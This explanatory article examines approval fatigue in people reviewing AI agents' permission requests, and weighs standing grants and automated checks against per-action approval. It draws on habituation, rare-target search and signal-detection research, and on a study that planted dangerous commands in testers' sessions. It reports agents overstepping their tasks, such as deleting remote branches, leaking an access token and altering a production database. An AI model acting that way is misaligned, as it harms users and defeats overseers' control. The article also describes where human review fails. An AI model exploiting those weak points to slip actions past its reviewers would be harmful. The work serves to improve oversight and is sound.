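# Approval fatigue in the human oversight of automated systems, and standing grants that are limited in scope and time

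## What are approval fatigue and standing grants?

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer more and more requests for permission from an automated system. Today the term comes up mostly in discussions of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a command line, an email account or a database. Many agents pause before an action and send an approval request to a person, the reviewer, who allows or refuses it. A standing grant is a proposed remedy in which the reviewer approves a class of actions in advance, within limits, so that the agent does not need approval for each one.

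Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a day's work on an online shop. By evening the agent has made 120 approval requests: 80 to edit files, 25 to run the project's tests, 10 to install packages (ready-made code from outside the company), 3 to send messages to other people and 2 to change a database. This is an ordinary load. Anthropic's announcement about its own coding agent, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the number at dozens or hundreds of security decisions per developer per day. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that a single instruction to tidy up a login module can trigger dozens of prompts.

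Suppose 118 of the 120 requests are harmless and two are not. One of the messages would send a customer list to an address outside the company, and one of the database changes would alter the live database instead of the test copy. The base rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer should refuse, which is 2 in 120, or about 1.7%. The catch rate is the share of those bad requests that she refuses. If she refuses the message but approves the database change, her catch rate is 50%.

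The catch rate is hard to measure, because someone first has to know which requests were bad. The approval rate is much easier to collect but is a poor substitute. A perfect reviewer in this example approves 118 of 120 requests, or 98.3%. So does a reviewer who refuses two harmless edits at random and approves both bad requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which on its own is consistent with excellent review. The company interprets the figure as a sign that many people click by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the time when the agent presents a whole plan. This shows that people do refuse, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as the approach or the amount of work. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore suggests reflexive approval but doesn't prove it.

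### What a "yes" can mean

Request number 97 is to install a package. In a considered "yes", the developer reads the package's name, checks that the task needs it and that it is not a look-alike, and then allows it. She could also come to allow it in several other ways.

Approval fatigue is defined by a change over time. She would have made that check at request 5 but no longer makes it at request 97. This comes partly from habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability in their responses to a consultation on agent security by NIST, the US standards institute.

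Rubber-stamping is approving without judging the request, whatever the cause. The word describes what the reviewer did and leaves open why.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The developer may read the request carefully, see the agent's remark that the package is standard and safe, and accept that remark without checking for herself. She can do this even on the first request of the morning, when she isn't tired.

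Alert fatigue is an older term, familiar from hospital software, for people responding less to warnings when many of them are irrelevant or repeated. A reviewer who saw the same caution about unknown publishers on nine earlier installations may not notice it on the tenth. Unlike a warning, which can be ignored, an approval request holds up the agent until someone answers, so the reviewer has a reason to click quickly.

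These approvals all look the same in the log, but they need different remedies. Sending fewer requests might help a tired reviewer, but it does little for the common problem of a reviewer who cannot tell what a command will do. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports analyzed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval of everything because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 (some reports fall in both groups), the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, so even a well-rested reviewer who reads the whole prompt cannot judge what they are approving.

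Anthropic's data also support this. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This is a planted test, a harmless imitation of a bad request used to measure the catch rate. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, a drop consistent with approval fatigue. The low initial rate is more surprising, since testers who had barely begun let through roughly five in six dangerous commands. Fatigue cannot explain those early misses, because the testers had not yet had time to tire. Working in a throwaway environment instead of on their own projects may well have made them careless, so 17% is probably not a good estimate for someone guarding a live database.

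Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of the 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate. Some interviewees also relaxed, arguably sensibly, when the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach.

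Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. The warning applies to any remedy that relies on past approvals. If the developer in the example approved 80 file edits without reading them, those approvals are weak evidence that she would want to allow file edits in general.

### Between asking every time and never asking

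*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes approvals from grants. An approval confirms one sensitive operation or widens what the agent may do. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions.

A standing grant, as the term is used here, covers future actions and has three limits. Its scope is the set of actions, resources, argument values and amounts it covers. Its expiry is when it lapses automatically, after which somebody has to decide whether to renew it. Revocation is the withdrawal of the grant before it expires.

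At nine in the morning, the developer in the example could allow the agent to edit files inside the shop's checkout folder until six in the evening, and she could cancel this permission at any time. If all 80 edits fall inside that folder, she answers 40 requests that day instead of 120. The agent must ask again to edit a file outside the folder or to edit any file after six. It also still needs her approval to send the customer list to anyone, because permission to edit files does not include permission to send them.

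File edits suit this treatment because version control, which stores every earlier state of the code, lets her inspect and undo them later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the same reason for allowing edits inside the project folder without review. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) generalizes the idea, proposing standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. For other tasks, it proposes access that lasts only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate. By that standard, the two database changes clearly still need the reviewer's approval. The ten package installations are harder to classify because installing packages is routine but brings in outside code.

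Current products tend toward one extreme or the other. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that fell under a permission, and they found no way to give it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

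Users who tire of approving each action often give blanket permission instead. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

A "don't ask again" button resembles a standing grant but usually lacks some of its limits. Wang and colleagues object that such clicks only widen what an agent may do and offer no principled way to narrow it again. The scope can also be far broader than it appears. Anthropic treats a rule that lets the agent run any Python program as practically equivalent to allowing every shell command, since a program can do nearly anything the shell can.

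Another way to spare the reviewer is to have a second model judge each action. This has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026. The model decides case by case, whereas a person issues a standing grant in advance. Anthropic's system combines the two approaches. It keeps narrow permission rules in force but sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.

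### Why systems ask at all

Designers accept this much prompting partly because agents do cause damage. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents have deleted remote branches of a codebase after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. These are cases of overreach, meaning actions that go beyond the task the agent was given. Often only the user can recognize overreach. In an example from Wang and colleagues, whether it is safe to delete every temporary file in a folder depends on how the user works, which a fixed rule cannot capture.

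Approval also assigns responsibility. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the demand for human oversight to harm prevention, ethical priorities and legal compliance, and observe that the burden currently falls almost entirely on users. An approval request attaches a reviewer's name to an action even if the reviewer was not paying attention, which suits the vendor more than the reviewer.

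Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, as appropriate, to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

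The article does not mention approval fatigue or require a person to approve each action. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Elsewhere a provider could in principle rely on standing grants if oversight remained effective, but it is unclear what the law would accept as effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act for focusing on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. A requirement to make reviewers aware that they over-rely on a machine does not fix an interface that sends them 120 prompts a day.

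The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in July, moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Older papers often give the superseded date of August 2026. The stated reasons for the delay include late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight bodies. A coding agent at an online shop would ordinarily fall outside both groups, so the developer in the example answers her 120 requests because the vendor or her employer wants her to.

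It is unclear whether asking for fewer approvals, within limits, protects better than asking for more. With only 40 requests, a third as many, the reviewer can give each one more attention, and in the example both bad requests are still among them. But she had to write the grant before she knew what the agent would do. If one of the 80 file edits had been the dangerous action, nobody would have asked her about it. There is also some evidence against advance rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people who set their own rules beforehand blocked less overreach than people who decided action by action.

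## Why do people stop reading repeated requests?

The reason the developer stops reading requests determines whether sending fewer would protect her better. Psychologists and security researchers offer four explanations: repetition dulls the response to a familiar prompt, people overlook dangers they rarely encounter, attention declines during long periods of monitoring, and reading can take more time than it saves. All four may affect the same reviewer in one afternoon, but they call for different remedies. Most of the evidence comes from studies of browser warnings, X-ray images and letters on a screen, because experiments with AI agents' requests are recent.

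### Habituation

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain habituation with a theory from neurobiology. The first time someone sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. The brain then compares later warnings with that model, automatically and unconsciously, and responds less to the ones that match. A warning that doesn't match gets attention again. If this is right, a prompt can lose its effect even on a reviewer who intends to read it.

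Brain scans fit the theory. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centers dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning and kept falling with further exposures (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Anderson, Vance and colleagues saw a similar decline for pictures of ordinary software, but a more severe one for security warnings. Using eye tracking, Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues found that people habituated less to a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time (*Your Memory is Working Against You*, 2016).

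A single-session study cannot show whether a night's rest undoes the effect, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds apiece and rated how serious the warnings were. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day in the same form, and another 20 appeared four times a day in a different form each time: with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle and with a zoom. The researchers also added 20 new software images every day to separate habituation from tiredness, because habituation reduces attention only to images a participant has seen before, while tiredness reduces it to all images.

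On the first day, participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning. By the fifth day this had fallen to about 7.4. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Within a day, the count fell about a third more slowly for the changing warnings than for the unchanging ones. The overall decline of roughly a fifth is modest, and on the last day participants still looked at each warning for about two of its three seconds. But they were lying in a scanner with nothing else to look at, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would have obeyed the warnings.

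The same team did measure that in a three-week field experiment. Each weekday, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps from a store the researchers had built and passed off as someone else's. Before each download, a warning listed the app's permissions. The students had to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had passed a quiz on these rules. At the start they rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, the rate was 55% among students whose warning always looked the same and 76% among those whose warning kept changing in appearance.

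This is the best evidence that habituation matters outside the laboratory, partly because the design rules out two rival explanations. Rarity of bad cases can't explain the result, because more than a third of the 7,248 warnings listed a forbidden permission. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because students saw about five warnings a day. They could still have learned that breaking the rules did no harm, because the researchers had checked that the apps were safe. Both groups had the same chance to learn this, so it may explain the 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings, but not why the other group ended up 21 points lower.

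Habituation can also carry over from one kind of dialog to another. *Trained to accept* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent request, showing one to each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more the request resembled a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to years of compulsory license agreements, which they say had taught people to click "accept" on anything that looked like one.

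A developer who sees an agent's approval request for the first time has already spent years clicking through other dialogs. This may be partly why Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. If so, a vendor can't assume that reviewers will be attentive just because they saw few requests in the first hour.

If habituation is the cause, attention should improve with fewer repetitions, with breaks and with a new appearance. A new appearance is the easiest of these to add to a product, but its value for agents is uncertain. The students saw about five warnings a day, and a designer would struggle to make 120 a day look new. A new appearance also only draws attention to the prompt. If the prompt reads "run setup script", a red background doesn't help the developer understand what the script will do.

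People who see the same request repeatedly may not notice when its content changes. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, cites an experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed immediately. The same kind of change occurs when a dangerous command appears in a familiar approval dialog.

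### Rarity

People are also bad at finding things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of the same problem in cancer screening.

Experts, too, are more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarizes an experiment in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same cancer images under two conditions. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers when the images were mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when the images were in a set with many cancers. Because the images were the same, the difference cannot come from how hard the tumors were to see.

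How often each kind of danger appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may have had less practice with the rarest items. Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for the developer, whose two dangerous requests are of different kinds. A reviewer who has learned to watch for leaked data may not be watching for a change to the wrong database.

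Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty, shows how people can miss bad requests because they are rare, without becoming any less able to recognise them. The developer forms an impression of how suspicious each request is. Bad requests look more suspicious on average, but some harmless ones look just as suspicious, so she needs a threshold above which she refuses. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* combines this theory with the costs and benefits of the four outcomes: refusing a bad request, allowing a harmless one, refusing a harmless one and allowing a bad one.

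The best threshold is the one that keeps the total cost of her mistakes lowest. Let p be the base rate, R the cost of refusing a harmless request and M the cost of allowing a bad one. For a request with a given look, allowing it costs M times the chance that it is bad, and refusing it costs R times the chance that it is harmless. She should refuse when allowing would cost more. By Bayes' rule, that happens when the request's look is more than β times as likely to come from a bad request as from a harmless one, where

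β = ((1 − p) / p) × (R / M)

To turn β into a catch rate, suppose the suspicion scores of harmless and bad requests form two bell curves of equal width, with centers two standard deviations apart. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* uses the same spacing in its illustration. If harmless requests are centered on 0 and bad ones on 2, the best threshold is 1 + (ln β) / 2.

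| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in needless refusals | Best threshold | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1.7% (2 in 120) | 1 | 3.0 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1.7% (2 in 120) | 59 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

The developer is equally good at telling bad requests from harmless ones in all three rows. At a base rate of 50%, β is 1 and she catches 84% of the bad requests. At her actual base rate, β is 59 because she gets 59 harmless requests for every bad one. If allowing a bad request is as serious a mistake as blocking a harmless one, her best policy is to allow nearly everything, which catches only 15% of the bad requests.

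Leaking a customer list is far worse than making an agent ask again. If approving a bad request does 59 times as much harm as refusing a good one, that offsets how rare bad requests are, and a developer should be as suspicious as if half the requests were bad. She would then needlessly refuse about 19 requests a day, and few developers would put up with that for long.

In the formula, a tenfold rise in the stakes offsets a tenfold fall in the odds, as long as bad requests are rare. People seem to give the odds more weight than that. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people detect them, but that when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. So telling reviewers that a mistake would be catastrophic may help less than the formula predicts.

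Experiments on baggage screening show the predicted shift. As targets become rarer, people report fewer real targets, raise fewer false alarms, and decide faster that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The shifted threshold doesn't explain every miss, because searchers also look at fewer objects before they give up. Some misses happen because people have got used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it by mistake. Searchers correct some of these mistakes when they can take back their last answer, which is an argument for a short delay between approving an action and carrying it out.

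Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing searchers which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet did not help. Filming people improved their detection overall, but a gap remained between rare and common targets. Forcing people to wait before they answered did not remove the gap either, so graying out the "allow" button for a few seconds may not solve the problem.

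The effect of rarity disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. It came back when they also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a real target. Reviewers who had to pick the most dangerous-looking of ten actions on an approval screen might therefore look at the right one but still approve it.

The best-supported remedy is to plant bad cases so that they are less rare. Airports in many countries do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Becker and colleagues tested the principle on 102 students who searched for the letter T among Ls. One real trial in ten contained a T. In the experimental condition, the researchers added 50 trials to the 250 real ones, either in a block halfway through or scattered among them, and told the students after each added trial whether it had contained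 a T. Students then found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed very low. Later experiments in the series suggest that the added trials work because people come to expect the target more often. The feedback alone does not explain the gain.

The gain from these planted tests depended on how often the planted target matched the real one, so a reviewer who sees many fake data leaks may get no better at noticing a dangerous database change.

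The scattered version also involved a large increase in targets, from 10% to 25% of trials. To reach 25% in the developer's day, her employer would have to add about 37 fake bad requests to her 120 real ones, which would worsen her habituation and take up more of her time. Far fewer fake requests would be enough to measure her catch rate, but they might not improve it.

Other results are mixed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, though they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Adding a second reviewer would be expensive for every agent request, but could be reasonable for the two or three a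 day that could do lasting damage.

### Loss of vigilance

Attention also fades with time on a task, even when the task doesn't change. In a classic 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. Their detection rate fell noticeably within the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

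Findings from vigilance experiments may apply less directly to approval requests than people assume. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in these experiments is brief, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. A screening image, however, stays in view until the expert moves on. An approval request also stays in view, because the agent waits for an answer, so the developer can look away for ten minutes without missing anything. The experiments more closely resemble the situation of a reviewer who lets an agent run without prompts and watches its activity scroll past, ready to stop it.

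Long sessions could still wear down someone who answers prompts, but a falling catch rate alone doesn't show what has gone wrong. *Beyond detection rate* applies signal detection theory to the vigilance decrement, and the same bell curves show why this is useful.

Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of bad requests in the morning and 69% in the late afternoon. If she also refuses fewer harmless requests, 7% instead of 16%, she can still tell bad requests from harmless ones as well as before but has become more reluctant to refuse. If she refuses more harmless requests, 31% instead of 16%, she has become worse at telling them apart. A break should help a reviewer who confuses requests because she is tired, but it would help less if she has reasonably concluded, after a hundred harmless requests, that the next will be harmless too.

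The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers could therefore have happened because they were tired, had habituated to the prompt, or had learned from experience that the commands were nearly always safe. Knowing how often they refused harmless commands early and late in the session would help to show whether they became worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones or more reluctant to refuse any command.

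If tiredness is the cause, the remedy is rest, shorter sessions or a change of reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognize signs of fatigue. Rotation suits a company with a team of reviewers, but it does little for a developer who is both the agent's user and its only overseer.

### Reasonable neglect

Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that ignoring security advice is often sensible, because following it burdens people more than the attacks would. In explanations based on habituation, rarity and fatigue, by contrast, skipping a prompt is a failure.

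Herley's simplest example is an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. That averages six minutes per user per year, so advice that completely prevented the attack would be worth following only if it took each user no more than 0.98 seconds a day. Hardly any advice is that quick to follow. Herley estimates that if users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from phishing (fake sites that steal passwords).

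The same arithmetic works for approval requests. Suppose that reading one properly takes 20 seconds longer than clicking "allow", and that one request in 500 is bad. The developer has to read 500 requests to meet one bad one, which takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. If reading always exposes the bad request, it pays only when a bad action would cost more than that to put right. If reading exposes half of them, the action must cost more than about five and a half hours. In general, reading pays when

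harm > reading time / (base rate × share of bad requests that reading exposes)

Twenty seconds is a realistic time for judging a request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed 80 volunteers as they judged requests from an agent. The median decision took 16 seconds with a short description of the action, and between 33 and 39 seconds when the screen also showed the user's original instructions and the agent's earlier steps. More evidence can improve decisions, but it roughly doubles the time they take. At 33 seconds per request, the developer spends more than four and a half hours reviewing requests for each bad one she meets.

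By this standard, she should skim a request to edit a file under version control, because a mistake would take her only ten minutes to fix. She should read every request to send data outside the company, because a leaked customer list would do far more harm than the loss of three hours. A reviewer who treats all 120 requests alike will either waste time on most of them or read a few too carelessly.

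The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. Herley observes that banks reimbursed nearly all the money that customers lost to online fraud, so a careful customer mainly protected the bank. If an agent damages the live database, the shop may lose a week's work while the developer loses an afternoon. She may then be right, from her own point of view, to skip a request that her employer would want her to read. Better training won't fix this, but the employer could make reading quicker, set aside paid time for it, or stop relying on her for that decision.

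Herley's argument is weakest where the harm is rare and very large. He concedes that data on the frequency and cost of attacks are scarce, but he can still put a rough upper limit on the losses from everyday frauds. The damage a coding agent could do is harder to bound. A reviewer who doesn't read the requests also can't easily learn how often agents cause harm. The requests seem harmless to her because she has approved the bad ones without noticing, and she may learn the true rate only after something breaks.

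People adjust to how often an alarm is right, but not in the way the formula recommends. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people at another task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine, a pattern known as probability matching. If one approval request in 500 were harmful, someone who followed this pattern would read about one in 500, most likely a harmless one. They would spend some time reading and still probably miss the harmful request.

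If people ignore requests because reading them takes too much time and effort, the remedies are to make each request quicker to judge and to remove the requests that aren't worth judging. Changing the color of a prompt wouldn't get a developer to read it if she had already decided that it wasn't worth her time.

### Warnings that people do heed

People do not ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how users of two browsers responded to more than 25 million real security warnings. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the page.

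| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. Earlier laboratory studies had found much worse results, partly because participants felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish their assigned task. This is a reason to be cautious about all laboratory figures for missed warnings, including those from Anthropic's throwaway coding environment.

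Some of the variation seems sensible. Warnings about malicious software and phishing were almost always correct. Identity warnings were often wrong, because they also appear when the owner of a legitimate site has set it up incorrectly. Four years earlier, Herley could find no case in which such a warning had been right. People obeyed the reliable warnings and overrode the unreliable ones, much as one would expect from reasonable neglect and Bliss's experiment.

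Chrome's users overrode identity warnings twice as often as Firefox's, and reliability doesn't explain the difference. It may be partly because Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one suspicious site and visits a second site nine times. The same behavior gives an override rate of 50% in Firefox, where she overrides one of two warnings, and 90% in Chrome, where she overrides nine of ten. Some of the gap could therefore come from how overrides are counted. The extra warnings may also have led Chrome's users to pay less attention, but the study couldn't separate the two effects.

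Firefox's remembered decision is an early mechanism similar to the standing grant, with a narrow scope and no expiry. Users did not accept this option automatically. In about a fifth of cases where they opened the dialog for trusting a site, they unticked the box for making the exception permanent.

In Chrome, users overrode the most common identity warning more often and faster than the others. It made up 56% of the total, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. Warnings about expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through them 57% of the time. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with fatigue, but they also suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site worked before. Surprise would fit the theory of habituation equally well.

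Extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome required two clicks to bypass a malware warning and Firefox required only one, yet Chrome users bypassed the warning more often. Of the people who reached the last of Firefox's three steps for trusting an unverified site, about 85% completed it. People seem to decide once and then click as many times as required, so a second "are you sure?" is unlikely to prevent a careless approval.

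Later results confirm that a warning's design affects how people respond to it. After Google redesigned Chrome's identity warning, nearly 30% more users turned back, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues reported in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). The team also wanted to make the warning easy to understand, but failed. That failure is tolerable in a browser, because turning back is usually safe and loses the user little. But a reviewer who refuses an agent's requests without understanding them will also block a lot of useful work, and will soon want to switch the prompts off.

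Browser warnings are also much less frequent than approval requests. In Chrome's data, browsers that displayed any identity warnings displayed an average of fewer than four in about five weeks. The developer gets more requests than that by early morning. The browser results show that people can respond well to a warning that is rare, usually right and clearly worded, but an agent's approval request is seldom any of these.

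### What fewer requests can and cannot fix

The explanations lead to different predictions about the standing grant that reduces the developer's day from 120 requests to 40. It should reduce habituation, because she sees the same box a third as often. It also cuts the time needed to read every request, at 20 seconds each, from 40 minutes a day to 13.

The rarity of bad requests is harder to fix. The grant in the example removes only harmless file edits, so the share of bad requests rises from 1.7% to 5%. In the bell-curve model with both kinds of error weighted equally, the developer's best catch rate then rises from 15% to 32%, but she still approves most of the bad requests. If only one request in 500 is bad, removing two-thirds of the requests, all harmless, raises the catch rate from about 2% to 6%. Nearly all the requests she sees are still harmless, so she will still expect the next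 one to be harmless.

A badly chosen grant can cover bad actions in the same proportion as harmless ones. The share of bad actions among the remaining requests then stays the same, and the agent carries out some bad actions without asking anyone.

An experiment with three groups of reviewers could show which explanation matters more. The first group would answer 120 requests, of which six were bad, the second would answer 40, of which two were bad, and the third would answer 120, of which two were bad. The first two groups have the same base rate of 5%, so if the second catches a larger share of its bad requests, the number of requests matters in itself, as habituation and fatigue predict. The first and third groups answer the same number of requests, so if the first catches a larger share, rarity matters. Reasonable neglect predicts the same difference, since reading is more worthwhile when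 more requests are bad. To distinguish rarity from reasonable neglect, the researchers would also have to vary how long a request takes to read.

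## How often do people catch a bad request from an AI agent?

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure it reported had risen to 97%. Salerno and colleagues cite the 93% figure as a sign of approval fatigue.

Neither figure reveals the catch rate. If 1% of requests are bad, even a perfect reviewer approves 99%.

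An approval rate does put a ceiling on the catch rate if enough of the requests are bad. Reviewers can't have caught more bad requests than they refused in total, so

catch rate ≤ refusal rate / base rate

If reviewers refuse 3% of requests and 10% of requests are bad, they catch at most 30% of the bad ones. If 3% or fewer are bad, they could be catching anywhere from none to all of them. Anthropic doesn't say what share of Claude Code's requests are bad, only that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the maximum catch rate for Claude Code is unknown.

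The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half, which could mean that users grew more careless, that newer models asked for fewer things users didn't want, or that the later count covered a different mix of users. Some refusals also have nothing to do with danger. A developer may say no because she would rather do the job another way.

### A planted test with 1,053 people

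Anthropic recruited the testers for its planted test through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of sampling error for the human figure is only about two percentage points either way, so any serious error must come from the study's design.

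Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rarely caught what the check missed. They refused only about 5% of the commands it let through, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Using both together would have stopped 943 commands, instead of 937 with the check alone. Six refusals are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, but the pattern would make sense if the commands that got past the check also looked more innocent to people.

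A high catch rate is only impressive if the reviewer also lets harmless requests through, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused harmless commands. In an earlier evaluation, in March, Anthropic found that its automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, which were presumably less blatant than the planted commands. Those 52 cases can't give a fair human catch rate for comparison, because Anthropic drew some of them from sessions where an employee had refused the action.

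### How much of the failure is fatigue?

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% during a session, but this fall accounts for few of the misses. If the rate had stayed at 17%, about 179 testers would have refused instead of 143, which would have reduced the 910 misses by 36, or 4%.

Fatigue would matter more over a full working day. Suppose the developer with 120 requests catches 17% of the bad ones among her first 50 requests and 5% among the other 70. If bad requests are spread evenly, she catches 10% overall. Eliminating fatigue would raise that to 17%, and she would still approve about five out of six bad requests.

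Fatigue may not explain the fall. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study compares different people at different points. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the command at random. If the position wasn't random, the people tested late may have been more careless from the start, because people who click without reading get through more prompts.

Suppose half the testers catch 29% of dangerous commands, the other half catch 5%, and nobody tires. Testing everyone early gives an average of 17%. If only the careless half reach 50 prompts, testing at that point gives 5%.

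The late group was also fairly small. If testers in the middle of a session scored somewhere between 5% and 17%, an overall rate of 13.6% means that at most about 300 testers were in the late group, and its 5% rate would come from about 15 refusals or fewer. Some real decline is still likely, since the three-week experiment with app permissions followed the same students throughout and found a decline.

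The throwaway environment may have lowered the catch rate from the start, because a tester could have recognized the danger and approved the command anyway. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of developers said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

This reasoning would lower the human score without affecting the automated one, so the gap between 13.6% and 89% may exaggerate the check's advantage in real projects. Asking testers afterwards what the command would have done could have shown which testers never read it and which read it and didn't mind.

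Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made the automated check the default, and a low human score supported that decision. An outside team could provide better evidence by planting commands in developers' own projects, with their employers' consent.

### Damage in real projects

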